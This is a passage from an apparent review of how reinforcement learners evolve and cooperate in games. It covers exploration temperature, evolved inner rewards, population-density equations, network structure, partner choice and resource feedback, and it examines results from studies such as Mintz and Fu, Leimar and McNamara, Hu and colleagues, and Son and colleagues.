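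In a game with rewards of 0, 5, 9 and 10 for zero to three contributors, three residents at T = 0.5 each contribute 85% of the time and earn 8.50. A mutant with T = 0.6 contributes only 74% of the time, but its groupmates make up for this by contributing 89% of the time. The mutant earns 8.58 and can invade. Selection continues to raise the temperature until about 1.15, where the direct loss from exploring cancels the gain from the groupmates' response. On Mintz and Fu's map, such a game would appear at the maximum of 1.

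With rewards of 0, 2, 5 and 10, each contribution adds more than the last. An explorer's lapses then make its groupmates contribute less, so it loses both from the lapses themselves and from the lower contributions, and selection lowers the temperature. In a linear game, where every contribution adds the same amount, groupmates don't respond to the lapses. The explorer still loses directly from them, so selection again lowers the temperature.

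### Checking the equation against the simulations

These results are only as good as the equation's prediction of where learning settles. Mintz and Fu's linear game provides a test, because its payoff difference is constant. There are five agents, no turnover, and each contribution returns 0.9 to every member and costs its giver 1. Contributing therefore always loses an agent 0.1. At rest, with T = 0.5,

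ln(x/(1 − x)) = −0.1/0.5 = −0.2

which gives a contribution rate of about 45%. In the simulations, however, agents with high learning rates and low discount factors contributed about 85% of the time, on average over 100 runs after 500 rounds. To contribute that often at T = 0.5, an agent must value contributing 0.87 more than defecting, although it is really worth 0.1 less.

Mintz and Fu also simulated a version in which each contribution returns 1.1. They write in the main text that learning favours contributing at 0.9 and defecting at 1.1, but their figure caption reverses this. The caption is right, because a contribution of 1 loses 0.1 when it returns 0.9 and gains 0.1 when it returns 1.1. The caption also describes the simulated rates as roughly the highest possible at this temperature, but by the equation the rate should reach only 55% even in the 1.1 game.

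A gap like this is not surprising, because the equation assumes slow learning and ignores that ordinary Q-learners update one action at a time. But the gap matters for the evolutionary results because the invasion fitness calculation uses payoffs from the equation. In the 0.9 game, agents who contribute 45% of the time earn about 1.6 a round, and those who contribute 85% of the time earn about 3.0. According to the equation, selection in this game should lower the temperature until contributions disappear. Fast learners whose estimates wrongly favour contributing might evolve differently, since a lower temperature could make them contribute more.

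Mintz and Fu used simulations to estimate how likely a single mutant is to take over the population. They report that the results generally supported the map, but that limited computing power kept them from testing it thoroughly. The map is therefore good evidence about learners that follow the equation but much weaker evidence about Q-learners in general.

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, avoid this problem by choosing a learning rule, introspection dynamics, whose average payoffs they can calculate exactly. The Fermi formula gives the probability that a player switches to its other action. Each player has its own sensitivity to payoffs, 1/T, which evolves.

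When learners start out behaving completely at random, selection always favours some sensitivity at first. In the prisoner's dilemma, sensitivity often keeps rising without limit because the more sensitive player defects more and earns more. Even though Couto and colleagues' model does not penalise precise learning, sensitivity stops rising at a finite value in many snowdrift games, where a noisy learner can earn more than a precise one.

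Their example is a snowdrift game in which a defector earns 1.5 against a cooperator, who earns 0.1. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. Suppose a noisy learner with T = 0.5 is in the worse role, cooperating with a defector. Switching to defection would lower its payoff by only 0.1, so it makes this mistake 45% of the time when it gets a chance to revise its action. Both players then earn nothing, and a less noisy partner soon switches to cooperation. This puts the noisy learner in the better role, which it leaves only 27% of the time when it can revise, because leaving would lower its payoff by 0.5. Over a long run, it spends more time in the better role than its partner does.

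In Mintz and Fu's model too, an agent can gain from noise because its partners adapt by cooperating more. The two models use different learning rules and games, so the effect is less likely to be a product of one model's details. But Couto and colleagues find that the outcome also depends on the learning rule, so a result for one rule may not hold for another.

### Learners that differ

Couto and colleagues found that in some stag hunts the population split into groups with different sensitivities. Such variety can change how a population behaves, as Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) show in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. Their 2,500 agents play a repeated donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Each agent has a probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates (reciprocity) and another after its partner defects (forgiveness). At every step, each agent adjusts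 both probabilities in the direction that most quickly raises its average payoff against the population.

When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average and everything else unchanged, the population approached a generous tit-for-tat that forgives about half of all defections.

Whether an agent gains by cooperating more depends on how strongly its partners reciprocate, measured by the difference between their two probabilities. An extra act of cooperation costs the agent c and raises the partner's probability of cooperating by this difference, so the agent gains only if the difference exceeds c/b. In both populations, forgiveness soon fell to its minimum. If all agents learn at the same rate, too few still reciprocate strongly by then, and defection takes over. Slow learners,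 however, have barely changed their initial strategies, and some still reciprocate. If enough do, agents again gain by cooperating more. Forgiveness then rises until the difference between the two probabilities equals c/b, at which point no agent gains by changing.

Wolfe and Plotkin assigned the learning rates and did not let them evolve, so their result does not show whether selection would preserve the slow learners that cooperation depends on.

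### Evolved rewards

So far, the inherited traits have governed how an agent learns. Evolution can also change the rewards an agent learns from. In animals, for instance, sugar is rewarding from birth, presumably because natural selection favoured a taste for it when it helped them survive. An agent's inner reward can differ from its fitness payoff, and selection acts on the inner reward only through the fitness of the behaviour it produces.

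*Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* (Leimar and McNamara, 2019) studies how evolution acts on learners in a public goods game where agents decide how much to invest. Groups stay together for many rounds, and each member learns by an actor-critic method. The benefit to each member depends on the group's average investment, and the cost of investing depends on the member's own quality. Agents learn from a perceived cost, which may be higher or lower than the true one. Those with a higher true payoff leave more offspring, who inherit their parents' bias in perceiving the cost.

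With the payoffs that Leimar and McNamara use for illustration, each member of a pair receives 1 + 4ā − ā², where ā is the average investment, and a high-quality member who invests a pays a²/2. These are the results for different perceptions:

| Pair | First member invests | Second member invests | First member's payoff | Second member's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both perceive the true cost | 1 | 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
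| First perceives an extra cost of 0.5 per unit | 0.63 | 1.13 | 3.54 | 3.10 |
| Both perceive an extra cost of 0.4 per unit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

An agent that overestimates its cost invests less, its partner learns to compensate, and the first agent comes out ahead, so accurate perception is not stable. The last row shows the evolutionary equilibrium, where both members are biased and both earn less than if neither were. The pair would do best if both invested 1⅓, earning 3.67 each, so evolution takes the learners further from the best outcome than learning alone did.

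The bias evolves because the learning is short-sighted. An agent that invests less sees its reward change immediately, but its partner responds many rounds later, and the agent does not connect that response with its own behaviour. Selection acts on the average payoff over all rounds, which includes the effect of the partner's response. In simulations of pairs with varying qualities, the evolved bias averaged −0.49, close to the predicted −0.50. The bias shrank towards zero in large groups, where the others respond less to any one member. Agents who invested alone evolved no bias on average.

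*Learning, exploitation and bias in games* extends the argument to games with two actions. Learning leads some members of a group to a beneficial action and others to a more selfish one with a higher payoff. Selection then favours a bias towards the selfish action, and the evolved rewards can differ considerably from the true payoffs.

### When learners come to value others' payoffs

Leimar and McNamara's agents evolve to undervalue the common project because their partners make up for what they fail to invest. Evolution favours agents that value others' payoffs only if the helper, or others who have inherited the same rewards, gain back what the helper gave up. Letting agents misperceive the game is not enough. In *Perceptual rationality*, agents evolved a wide range of perceived costs and benefits in a simple public goods game, but cooperation did not evolve at any multiplier for which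 the game was a social dilemma.

The benefit can come back through a partner who is also learning. In *Learning to Cooperate*, Dridi and Akçay (2017) let evolution set the inner reward for each of the four outcomes of a donation game: mutual cooperation, mutual defection, exploiting the partner and being exploited. Agents play with one partner for their whole lives and learn from these inner rewards, while their fitness depends on the true payoffs. Learning can settle on an outcome only if both partners have a positive inner reward for it.

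Purely other-regarding agents, whose inner rewards are positive whenever the partner gains, do badly. They find being exploited rewarding, so a selfish partner can keep exploiting them for life. In Dridi and Akçay's mathematical analysis, every other type considered could invade a population of these agents, although they could sometimes persist alongside other types. More successful agents had a positive inner reward for mutual cooperation and a negative one for being exploited. They can learn to cooperate with each other and to defect against selfish partners, much as a reciprocal strategy would.

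In simulations where the four inner rewards evolved freely, cooperation became more common as b/c rose, but selfish types never disappeared. When lives lasted 150 rounds, the population spent about 15–20% of the time in a purely selfish state at every b/c. When lives lasted 10 rounds, selfish types were most common at every b/c, because conditional cooperators had too little time to learn to defect against them.

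Dridi and Akçay also ran a version in which the inner reward was a formula based on both players' payoffs. A simple bonus for the partner's payoff did not evolve, and at low b/c agents valued the partner's success negatively. Above a threshold in b/c, agents evolved to value the product of the two payoffs, which is high only when both players do well. This made it more common for one partner to cooperate while the other defected, but it did not increase mutual cooperation. A model can therefore produce evolved concern for others without more mutual cooperation, so the two are separate things to measure.

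The agents in McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, have a more flexible goal. They play repeated games with strategies that respond to both players' last moves, and they occasionally test a small change to their strategy. A selfish learner keeps a change that raises its own payoff. The alternative learner usually tries to raise the pair's total payoff, but it tries to reduce the gap between the two payoffs more often as that gap grows.

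With b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation from random starting strategies. When one learner used the alternative rule, most pairs did. That learner begins to cooperate to raise the total payoff, but its aim of equal payoffs stops it from cooperating unconditionally. It therefore moves towards a conditional strategy, against which a selfish partner earns more by cooperating. Both aims are necessary, because learners that pursued only the total were exploited, and those that pursued only equality often ended up with equally low payoffs.

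McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules compete under the replicator equation, using the payoffs after a given number of learning steps. When that number was below about 20, selfish learning won. Above about 60, the alternative rule took over even from a small initial share. In between, whichever rule was common enough at the start won. The pattern agrees with Dridi and Akçay's results for short-lived agents. Valuing a partner's payoff is an initial sacrifice that benefits the learner only if the relationship lasts long enough for the partner to learn. The alternative rule also cannot invade in games where two selfish learners already achieve the highest possible average payoff, even if they divide it unfairly.

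Both studies match agents in lasting pairs, where one agent's behaviour has a large effect on what the other learns. This effect is weaker in larger groups, so the evolution of other-regarding rewards is more likely to depend on how agents meet or reproduce. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* with neural-network learners in two sequential social dilemmas, where five agents at a time collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clean up waste. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Each agent's reward is the apples it collects plus an inner reward, which a small evolving neural network calculates from all five agents' recent rewards.

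| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| No inner reward | Almost no apples in Cleanup; about 400 in Harvest, as many as agents get by picking at full speed |
| Own reward network, random groups | No improvement in Cleanup; moderate improvement in Harvest |
| Own reward network, cooperative agents grouped together | High total rewards in both games |
| One reward network shared by the group, random groups | Equally high total rewards |

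In random groups, an agent whose network makes it care about others helps selfish competitors, so selection favours the selfish ones. Grouping agents by their recent cooperation directs the benefits to other cooperators. Agents without an inner reward did no better when grouped this way, so grouping alone was not enough. Evolution and learning therefore both contributed, as selection made agents care about others' apples and the agents learned to act on this by cleaning or showing restraint.

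The shared network succeeded for a different reason. Wang and colleagues evolved the reward networks in a separate population, gave all five members of a group the same network, and scored it by the group's total reward. No agent could have a more selfish network than its partners, which removed the competition that makes other-regarding rewards hard to evolve. The result therefore supports selection between groups but does not explain how such an arrangement would arise. The evolved networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was roughly enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding, while Harvest needed a more complicated network, so a single fixed degree of altruism might not have worked in both.

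The benefits can also reach agents with the same inherited rewards when relatives interact. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each Q-learner a sequence of genes and a reward equal to its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by the share of genes they had in common. If that share is h, cooperating changes a learner's reward by hb − c, so it should cooperate when h exceeds c/b. This is Hamilton's rule, the condition for kin selection.

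Rosseau and colleagues tested the rule with 64 agents, one for every possible sequence of six genes with two variants each. The agents could tell partners apart but could not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with partners above the predicted threshold and to defect against the rest. At c/b = 0.4, for example, the rule predicts cooperation between agents that share at least three of their six genes. In a second experiment, agents had to treat every partner alike, and cooperation was more common when they mostly met members of their own genetic community. The genes stayed fixed, so the learners never had to compete for survival with selfish agents.

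## How are large and networked populations of learners modelled?

Most of the models described so far either give each of a few learners its own equation or simulate every agent separately. Neither approach suits a large population. A thousand learners need at least a thousand equations, and these are all linked because each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

Classical evolutionary models avoid this problem because each agent has a fixed strategy. In a well-mixed population, the modeller only needs to know the share of cooperators. To predict how a population of learners will change, the modeller has to know how policies are distributed among the agents. Suppose every agent in one population cooperates half the time, while in a second population half the agents always cooperate and the rest always defect. The cooperation rate is 50% in both. But the agents in the first population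 are undecided and will change quickly as they learn, whereas Cross learners in the second will never change because they no longer try the other action.

### One equation for the whole population

Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, replace the thousand equations with one. Let p(x, t) be the density of agents whose probability of cooperating is x at time t, and let v be the speed at which an agent with that policy changes it, taken from the equation for a single learner. Now consider a narrow band of policies, such as those between 0.50 and 0.51. Agents enter the band across one edge and leave across the other, at a rate equal to the density times the speed at that edge. The number of agents in the band changes by the difference between the two flows. As the band shrinks, this becomes

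∂p/∂t = −∂(pv)/∂x

The same equation describes traffic on a road, where cars bunch up if those behind are faster than those in front.

The speed v usually depends on the share of agents that cooperate, which is the average of x over the distribution. The modeller therefore calculates this average, moves the whole distribution by a small step and repeats. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of agents.

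Hu and colleagues derive the equation by adding up the ways agents can arrive at a policy and subtracting the ways they can leave it. They then assume that each agent's policy follows the single-learner equation exactly. This removes chance from the model, so once two agents have the same policy, their policies remain identical. In a simulation, their policies would diverge because one agent might explore more or meet more cooperators by chance.

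### What the average hides

Hu and colleagues apply the equation to Cross learners in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. A defector earns 1.5 times the share of cooperators in the population, and a cooperator earns 0.5 less than that. The speed is therefore

v = −0.5x(1 − x)

and the cooperation rate falls at 0.5 times the population average of x(1 − x). If m is the average of x, then the average of x(1 − x) is m(1 − m) minus the variance of x. Cooperation therefore falls more slowly when agents differ more. An equation for m alone leaves this out. Adding an equation for the variance does not solve the problem, because the variance changes at a rate that depends on further details of the distribution.

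In this game we can work out the paths by hand, because every agent's odds of cooperating, x/(1 − x), shrink by the same factor, exp(−0.5t). The table shows average cooperation in four populations that all start at 50%. At a learning rate of 0.01, t = 10 corresponds to 1,000 rounds.

| Starting policies | t = 0 | t = 4 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates 50% of the time | 50% | 12% | 0.7% |
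| Half cooperate 90% of the time, half 10% | 50% | 28% | 3% |
| Half cooperate 99% of the time, half 1% | 50% | 47% | 20% |
| Half always cooperate, half always defect | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the third population at t = 10, half the agents still cooperate 40% of the time and the other half almost never cooperate. A modeller who saw only the 20% average could easily conclude that every agent cooperates 20% of the time.

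The fourth population never changes. Hu and colleagues point out that Cross learners have countless such resting states, since any mixture of agents who each choose one action with certainty will stay as it is. If the agents imitated each other instead, the same mixture would not last, because cooperators would copy the higher-earning defectors.

### Distributions of Q-values

For Q-learners, the modeller has to track Q-values instead of policies, as in the corrected model of two Q-learners. With two actions, the density p therefore depends on two Q-values, and the equation has a flow for each:

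∂p/∂t = −∂(pv₁)/∂Q₁ − ∂(pv₂)/∂Q₂, where vᵢ = αxᵢ(πᵢ − Qᵢ)

The factor xᵢ is the same correction for how often the agent updates each value.

In the same prisoner's dilemma at T = 0.5, Hu and colleagues' Q-learners settled at about 70% defection. At the equation's rest point, every agent's Q-values equal the true payoffs, which differ by 0.5, so each agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5/0.5)), or 27%, and defects 73% of the time. As with two players, this cooperation comes only from exploration. Exploration also eventually leads all the agents to the same policy, whereas Cross learners can preserve their differences.

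Exploration changed the outcome in a game where agents choose between Mac and Windows computers, and each type becomes more valuable as more agents use it. Mac is the better choice if more than a third of the population uses it. Starting from 28% Mac, Cross learners all moved to Windows, but Q-learners moved to Mac. Hu and colleagues conclude that Q-learners are less sensitive to their starting point. That holds at this temperature, where the only resting point is at about 98% Mac. At a much lower temperature there would also be a resting point near 100% Windows, just as the stag hunt had a hare equilibrium until the temperature rose.

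Hu and colleagues compared the equation with simulations of 1,000 agents, averaged over 100 runs, and found a close match for Cross learning, Q-learning and a gradient method. They caution against using it for populations with a network structure or with different kinds of learners. The derivation requires all agents to have the same learning rule and settings, and any two agents with the same policy or Q-values to earn the same reward. Wolfe and Plotkin's population with mixed learning rates doesn't meet the first requirement, and agents with different neighbours don't meet the second.

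### 200,000 learners who meet at random

Simulation does not need these assumptions, but it used to be too slow for populations of this size. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 policy-gradient learners by making use of the agents' interacting only in pairs. At each step, their program pairs all the agents at random and calculates their updates together as one batch of matrix operations. ("Batch" here describes the computation and does not mean that agents average over many rounds.) Thousands of steps take seconds on a consumer graphics card.

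Each agent updates using its exact expected payoff against its partner's policy, so it must know that policy. The only randomness during learning comes from which agents meet.

Bouteiller and colleagues compared plain policy gradient learning with LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). A plain learner responds only to the partner's current policy, whereas a LOLA learner predicts how the partner's policy will change after the encounter, assuming that the partner is a plain learner, and maximises its payoff against the predicted policy. The LOLA learner therefore accounts for both how the partner's policy is already changing and how its own policy will affect what the partner learns.

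In their stag hunt, a hare is always worth 1, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and two stag hunters get s each. If s = 1.8, the learning rates are 1, and both players hunt stag half the time, stag earns 0.9 on average. This is 0.1 less than hare, so a plain learner moves towards hare. A LOLA learner predicts that its partner will also move towards hare, which lowers the value of stag by another 0.02. But it also takes into account that if it hunts stag more often, its partner will learn to do so too, which is worth 0.20. Together these effects favour stag by 0.08, so the LOLA learner moves towards stag.

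The simulations started with policies spread around 50%. Populations of plain learners all ended up hunting hare, while populations of LOLA learners all ended up hunting stag. In mixed populations with s = 1.8, LOLA learners led everyone to hunt stag if they made up more than 86% of the total. This threshold fell as s rose and reached zero at s = 2, where a plain learner is indifferent between stag and hare at the starting point.

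In such a large population, a LOLA learner almost never meets the same partner again soon, so other agents get most of the benefit from its influence on that partner's learning. The resulting cooperation is still stable, because once everyone hunts stag, nobody gains by switching to hare. But LOLA would not help in a one-shot donation game, because the partner gains c by defecting whatever the agent does. The agent therefore cannot influence what its partner learns, and LOLA reduces to the plain learning rule.

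In hawk-dove, the population average again hid how individual agents behaved. A LOLA learner playing against itself chose hawk 70% of the time, which is worse for both sides than the equilibrium. But in the large population, under both rules, some agents almost always played hawk and the rest almost always played dove, and the average matched the equilibrium. If two hawks get −2 each, two doves get 1 each, and a hawk gets 2 from a dove, that average is one third hawks. LOLA learners settled on one action sooner, but their population took longer to reach the equilibrium average.

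The agreement with the equilibrium depends on random pairing. Bouteiller and colleagues note that if pairs were permanent, one agent in each would play hawk and the other dove, as the two learners did earlier, so half the population would be hawks.

In rock-paper-scissors, plain learners split into three equal groups, each playing the same action nearly all the time. Policy-gradient learners adapt very slowly when their choice of action is almost certain, so most agents stayed where they were. After about 4,000 steps, random drift had made the groups slightly unequal. A few agents then moved towards the action that beat the largest group, which created a new largest group, and the population began to cycle. LOLA learners all converged on playing each action a third of the time, even when 70% of the population were plain learners.

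All these encounters are one-shot, and the agents remember nothing about their partners, so the simulations leave out reciprocity and reputation. They also don't include the prisoner's dilemma. Bouteiller and colleagues have a more general version of the program, which calculates gradients automatically. It is slower but could be extended to repeated games.

### Do clusters protect cooperators who learn?

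Clusters help cooperators survive on networks when agents imitate each other. Suppose agents on a square grid each play the donation game with their four neighbours, where b = 3 and c = 1, and a straight border separates cooperators from defectors. A cooperator at the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 5. The defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour and earns 3. If the defector copies the more successful cooperator, the cluster grows.

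A learner in the cooperator's position instead compares its own payoffs from cooperating and defecting. If it defects, it earns 9 instead of 5 that round, because it still benefits from three cooperators and saves the cost of helping four neighbours. The cluster therefore gives it no reason to cooperate unless its neighbours respond to its actions.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, compared Q-learners with imitators on a grid of 10,000 agents. Each agent plays a public goods game with its four nearest neighbours. The Q-learners observe only whether cooperators outnumber, equal or are outnumbered by defectors among these neighbours, and they use α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The imitators use the Fermi rule at T = 0.1. In a third version, Q-learners can also stay out of the game for a fixed income of 1. The table gives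 the multiplier r above which cooperation appeared, and how much an agent immediately loses at that r by contributing one unit to a group of five.

| Rule | Multiplier needed | Immediate loss per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.59 | 0.08 |
| Q-learning | 3.29 | 0.34 |
| Q-learning with the option to stay out | 2.02 | 0.60 |

Cooperation therefore appeared among Q-learners in a much harsher dilemma. Cooperating Q-learners were also scattered evenly over the grid, whereas cooperating imitators formed clusters. *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol* (Xie and Szolnoki, 2025) likewise found no large clusters in a model that combines reputation with a variant of Q-learning designed to avoid overestimating rewards. Some agents in that model kept switching between cooperation and defection.

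Zheng and colleagues attribute the cooperation mainly to agents surrounded mostly by defectors. If such an agent defects too, its neighbourhood may lose its last cooperators, and then nobody earns anything. If it contributes, the neighbourhood may recover. Cooperation failed when agents gave little weight to the future or forgot past experience quickly, which fits this explanation. But for a typical agent, the Q-values of the two actions stayed almost equal and alternated in which was higher. The false equilibrium in the donation game has the same feature, so the lower multiplier does not by itself prove that contributing benefits an agent.

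The option to stay out helped because it limited free-riding, and defectors never exceeded about 20% of the population. The threshold of r = 2.02 is close to r = 2, above which members of a fully cooperative group each earn more (r − 1) than the outside income of 1. But a higher multiplier did not always help, as cooperation fell when r rose from 2.13 to 2.50.

Clusters can form among reinforcement learners. In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues report that Wang, Shi and Zhou found that spatial structure sustained cooperation only when the neighbourhood in which agents play overlapped with the one in which they learn. Zheng and colleagues also describe Q-learners in overlapping groups who formed a chessboard pattern. As the multiplier rose, this pattern helped moderate cooperation emerge but hindered the transition to high cooperation.

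### How many neighbours?

The number of neighbours affects learners differently from imitators. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 Q-learners on a grid and gave each between 1 and 12 neighbours. The agents played the equivalent of a donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1 and could see how many neighbours had cooperated. After two million rounds, cooperation was highest with three neighbours. Agents with one neighbour cooperated only when exploring, while those with twelve switched actions in 14% of rounds and rarely cooperated twice in a row.

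Ku and colleagues conclude that agents need some information about their surroundings but can have too much. Information may not be the whole explanation, because an agent with twelve neighbours has only 13 states to learn about in two million rounds. Its own action also makes up only a twelfth of what each neighbour sees, so neighbours respond to it less, much as in the group-size condition for cooperation derived earlier. The low cooperation among agents with one neighbour may partly reflect how the model assigns neighbours. Each agent draws its neighbours from the four nearest positions, so an agent's only neighbour will often be observing a different agent.

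They also tested scale-free networks, in which a few agents, the hubs, have far more links than the rest. Cooperation peaked among agents with four neighbours and was close to zero among the hubs. Imitation produces the opposite pattern. A hub that cooperates successfully earns a large total payoff from its many games, its neighbours copy it, and their cooperation then benefits the hub. A learning hub lacks this advantage because it can defect without much affecting any one neighbour's surroundings.

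Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion with 32 deep Q-learners, which estimate Q-values with neural networks. In each round, agents played a prisoner's dilemma, equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 5, against randomly chosen neighbours. They could see only the opponent's last action. Son and colleagues ran 100,000 rounds on each of 300 networks of three types:

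| Network | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random links | Chance that any two agents are linked, from 10% to 100% | Nearly everyone defected in most networks above 20% |
| Small-world, average of four links per agent | Share of local links replaced by random ones | More defection with more random links |
| Scale-free | Links added with each new agent, from one to four | More defection with more links |

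Defection was also more common when the average path between two agents was short. In random networks with an average path below 2.5 links, all runs but one ended with mutual defection in more than 80% of games. In scale-free networks with an average path above 3 links, mutual defection never exceeded 60% of games.

Son and colleagues suggest that having many neighbours works like a lower discount factor, because an agent's next opponent is more likely to have a different strategy. The comparison is loose because opponents see an agent's last action whoever it was aimed at, so a defector can expect punishment from the next retaliator it meets, even a stranger. The number of neighbours cannot explain the small-world results, since the average number of links stayed the same. Son and colleagues attribute those results to path length, arguing that defection spreads faster when paths are short.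 But replacing local links with random ones also breaks up groups of agents who are all neighbours of each other, so the experiment does not isolate path length. The finding that denser networks reduce cooperation is better supported, because Ku and colleagues, using a different algorithm, also found this effect beyond about four neighbours.

### Choosing partners

Agents that can choose their partners can deny defectors the benefit of cooperation. Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each of 900 agents on a grid two neural networks. One selects which of the four neighbours to play with, and the other sets whether the agent cooperates or defects with all of them. Two neighbours play only if both agree. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1, defecting against a cooperator earns the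 temptation payoff, and the other outcomes earn nothing. Agents normally use their experience from the last four rounds.

With a temptation payoff of 1.1, 54% of agents cooperated under imitation and nearly all did under learning, with or without partner choice. At 1.2, learners reached 98% cooperation with partner choice and 18% without it. Neighbours were willing to play with cooperators 90% of the time and with defectors 55% of the time. This allowed clusters of cooperators to form, since a defector at the edge of a cluster could no longer rely on its neighbours to play. Even with partner choice, cooperation fell to 29% at 1.26. Agents that used only the latest round reached 64% cooperation at 1.2 and 19% at 1.22, while agents with four rounds of memory still cooperated at high levels at 1.22.

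However, the reward for Ren and Zeng's agents depends on more than their own payoffs. An agent's payoff gets more weight when more neighbours chose the same action. The reward also subtracts the population's average payoff for the other action, weighted by the number of neighbours who chose it. Suppose that the temptation payoff is 1.2, an agent plays with all four neighbours, and three of them cooperate. The agent earns 3 by cooperating and 3.6 by defecting. But with the average payoffs from the end of training, 3.52 for cooperators and 1.41 for defectors, its reward is 2.1 for cooperating and −0.7 for defecting. If all four neighbours defect, defecting gives the higher reward.

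The agents are therefore learning to play something closer to a stag hunt, in which it is best to do what most neighbours do. They cooperate more than agents that imitate, but this is weak evidence about self-interested learners. Comparing learners with and without partner choice gives better evidence, because both groups had this reward.

Son and colleagues' agents learned from their own payoffs alone, and partner choice helped them too. Any of the 32 agents could choose any other as a partner, based on the other's last 1, 5 or 10 actions. Mutual cooperation became common in all three cases, within about 50,000 rounds when agents saw only the last action and about 100,000 with longer histories. A longer history helps defectors choose whom to exploit. An agent that has cooperated ten times in a row probably cooperates unconditionally, whereas a retaliator's record is likely to include some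 defections, and a single cooperative action does not distinguish the two.

Telling agents who their opponent was did more harm when they saw only its last action, and mutual cooperation fell below 30%. With histories of 5 or 10 actions, it stayed above 50%, not clearly different from the runs without identities. Son and colleagues attribute this to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. Few agents choose to play with a defector, so it only needs to learn how to treat the partner it selects. A cooperator attracts many partners, and if it treats each identity separately, it has to learn to retaliate against every exploiter. With a longer history, it can apply what it has learned about one defector to others that behave the same way.

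### Mixing imitation and learning

In the models so far, each agent either imitates others or learns from its own rewards. Real agents might do both, and the 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues lists several models that mix the rules. Some combine Q-learning with the Fermi rule, and others combine either of these with tit-for-tat. In one model, an agent uses Q-learning to decide whether to take part in a group game and imitation to decide what to do there. According to the review, these studies often find that cooperation is highest when the two rules are mixed in a certain ratio.

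The earlier example of a border between cooperators and defectors suggests a possible reason for this. Imitators can expand a cluster of cooperators, but they cannot start one where everybody defects, because there is no cooperator to copy. Learners can start cooperating there through exploration or because their neighbours respond. But learners at the edge of an established cluster may discover that defecting pays and break it up. A mixture could therefore do better than either rule alone, as long as it does not contain too many learners. However, the models in the review use different games and rules, so their results do not establish a general law.

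The benefit also depends on the strength of the dilemma. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, studied mixed populations on networks whose links join whole groups instead of pairs. Learners reduced cooperation when the dilemma was weak but increased it when it was strong. The thresholds on the grid fit the result for strong dilemmas. With a multiplier between 3.29 and 4.59, cooperation dies out among imitators but survives among Q-learners, so adding learners to a population of imitators can only help cooperation.

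## What changes when behaviour alters the environment?

In a fishery, each action affects both today's payoffs and the game everyone will play later, whereas in the network models the payoffs stayed the same however many agents defected.

Researchers usually model this with stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. For every combination of state and actions, a stochastic game specifies each agent's reward and the probability of moving to each other state. The agents' policies determine how long the environment spends in each state, and the states determine which policies earn more reward. In the two-state donation game, this feedback made cooperation stable among patient learners who never punished anyone. It can also make learning less predictable. Barfuss and colleagues found in 2019 that learners in games with only two states could settle, cycle or behave chaotically.

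### A resource that changes with the strategies

Evolutionary theorists built models with this feedback before adding learning to them. In a 2016 model by Joshua Weitz and colleagues, strategies follow the replicator equation while a shared resource grows or shrinks. Let E be the level of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (abundant), and x the share of cooperators. A simple rule for the resource is

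dE/dt = E(1 − E)[ρx − (1 − x)]/τ

Here ρ is the ratio of what a cooperator restores to what a defector uses up, and τ is how slowly the resource responds. The resource grows when x is above 1/(1 + ρ), which is one third if ρ = 2.

We can take the payoffs from a game in Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*. When the resource is abundant, agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each agent 3, a lone cooperator earns 0, a lone defector earns 5 and mutual defection earns each agent 1. When the resource is depleted, these payoffs become 5, 1, 3 and 0, so cooperating is always better. In between, the payoffs are weighted averages of the two. Cooperating then earns an agent (1 + x)(1 − 2E) more than defecting, which is positive when the resource is less than half full.

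Under the replicator equation, this population cycles indefinitely. Defectors spread while the resource is abundant and deplete it. Scarcity then favours cooperators, who restore the resource, and defectors spread again. Weitz and colleagues called this an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

Huang, Cao and Wang (2020), in *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games*, used actor-critic learners in a similar model. They also found persistent oscillations when agents played a public goods game in the prosperous state and a game that favoured cooperation in the degraded one. They separately compared learners with agents that followed fixed rules, such as usually choosing the action with the higher payoff in the current round. Learning increased cooperation when the agents mostly faced weak dilemmas, such as the snowdrift game, and reduced it when they mostly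 faced the public goods game. But the comparison fixed the share of time spent in each state, so it does not show which agents would look after a resource better. The learners also pooled their experience into a single policy, which real competitors would be unlikely to do.

### Two players and a collapse

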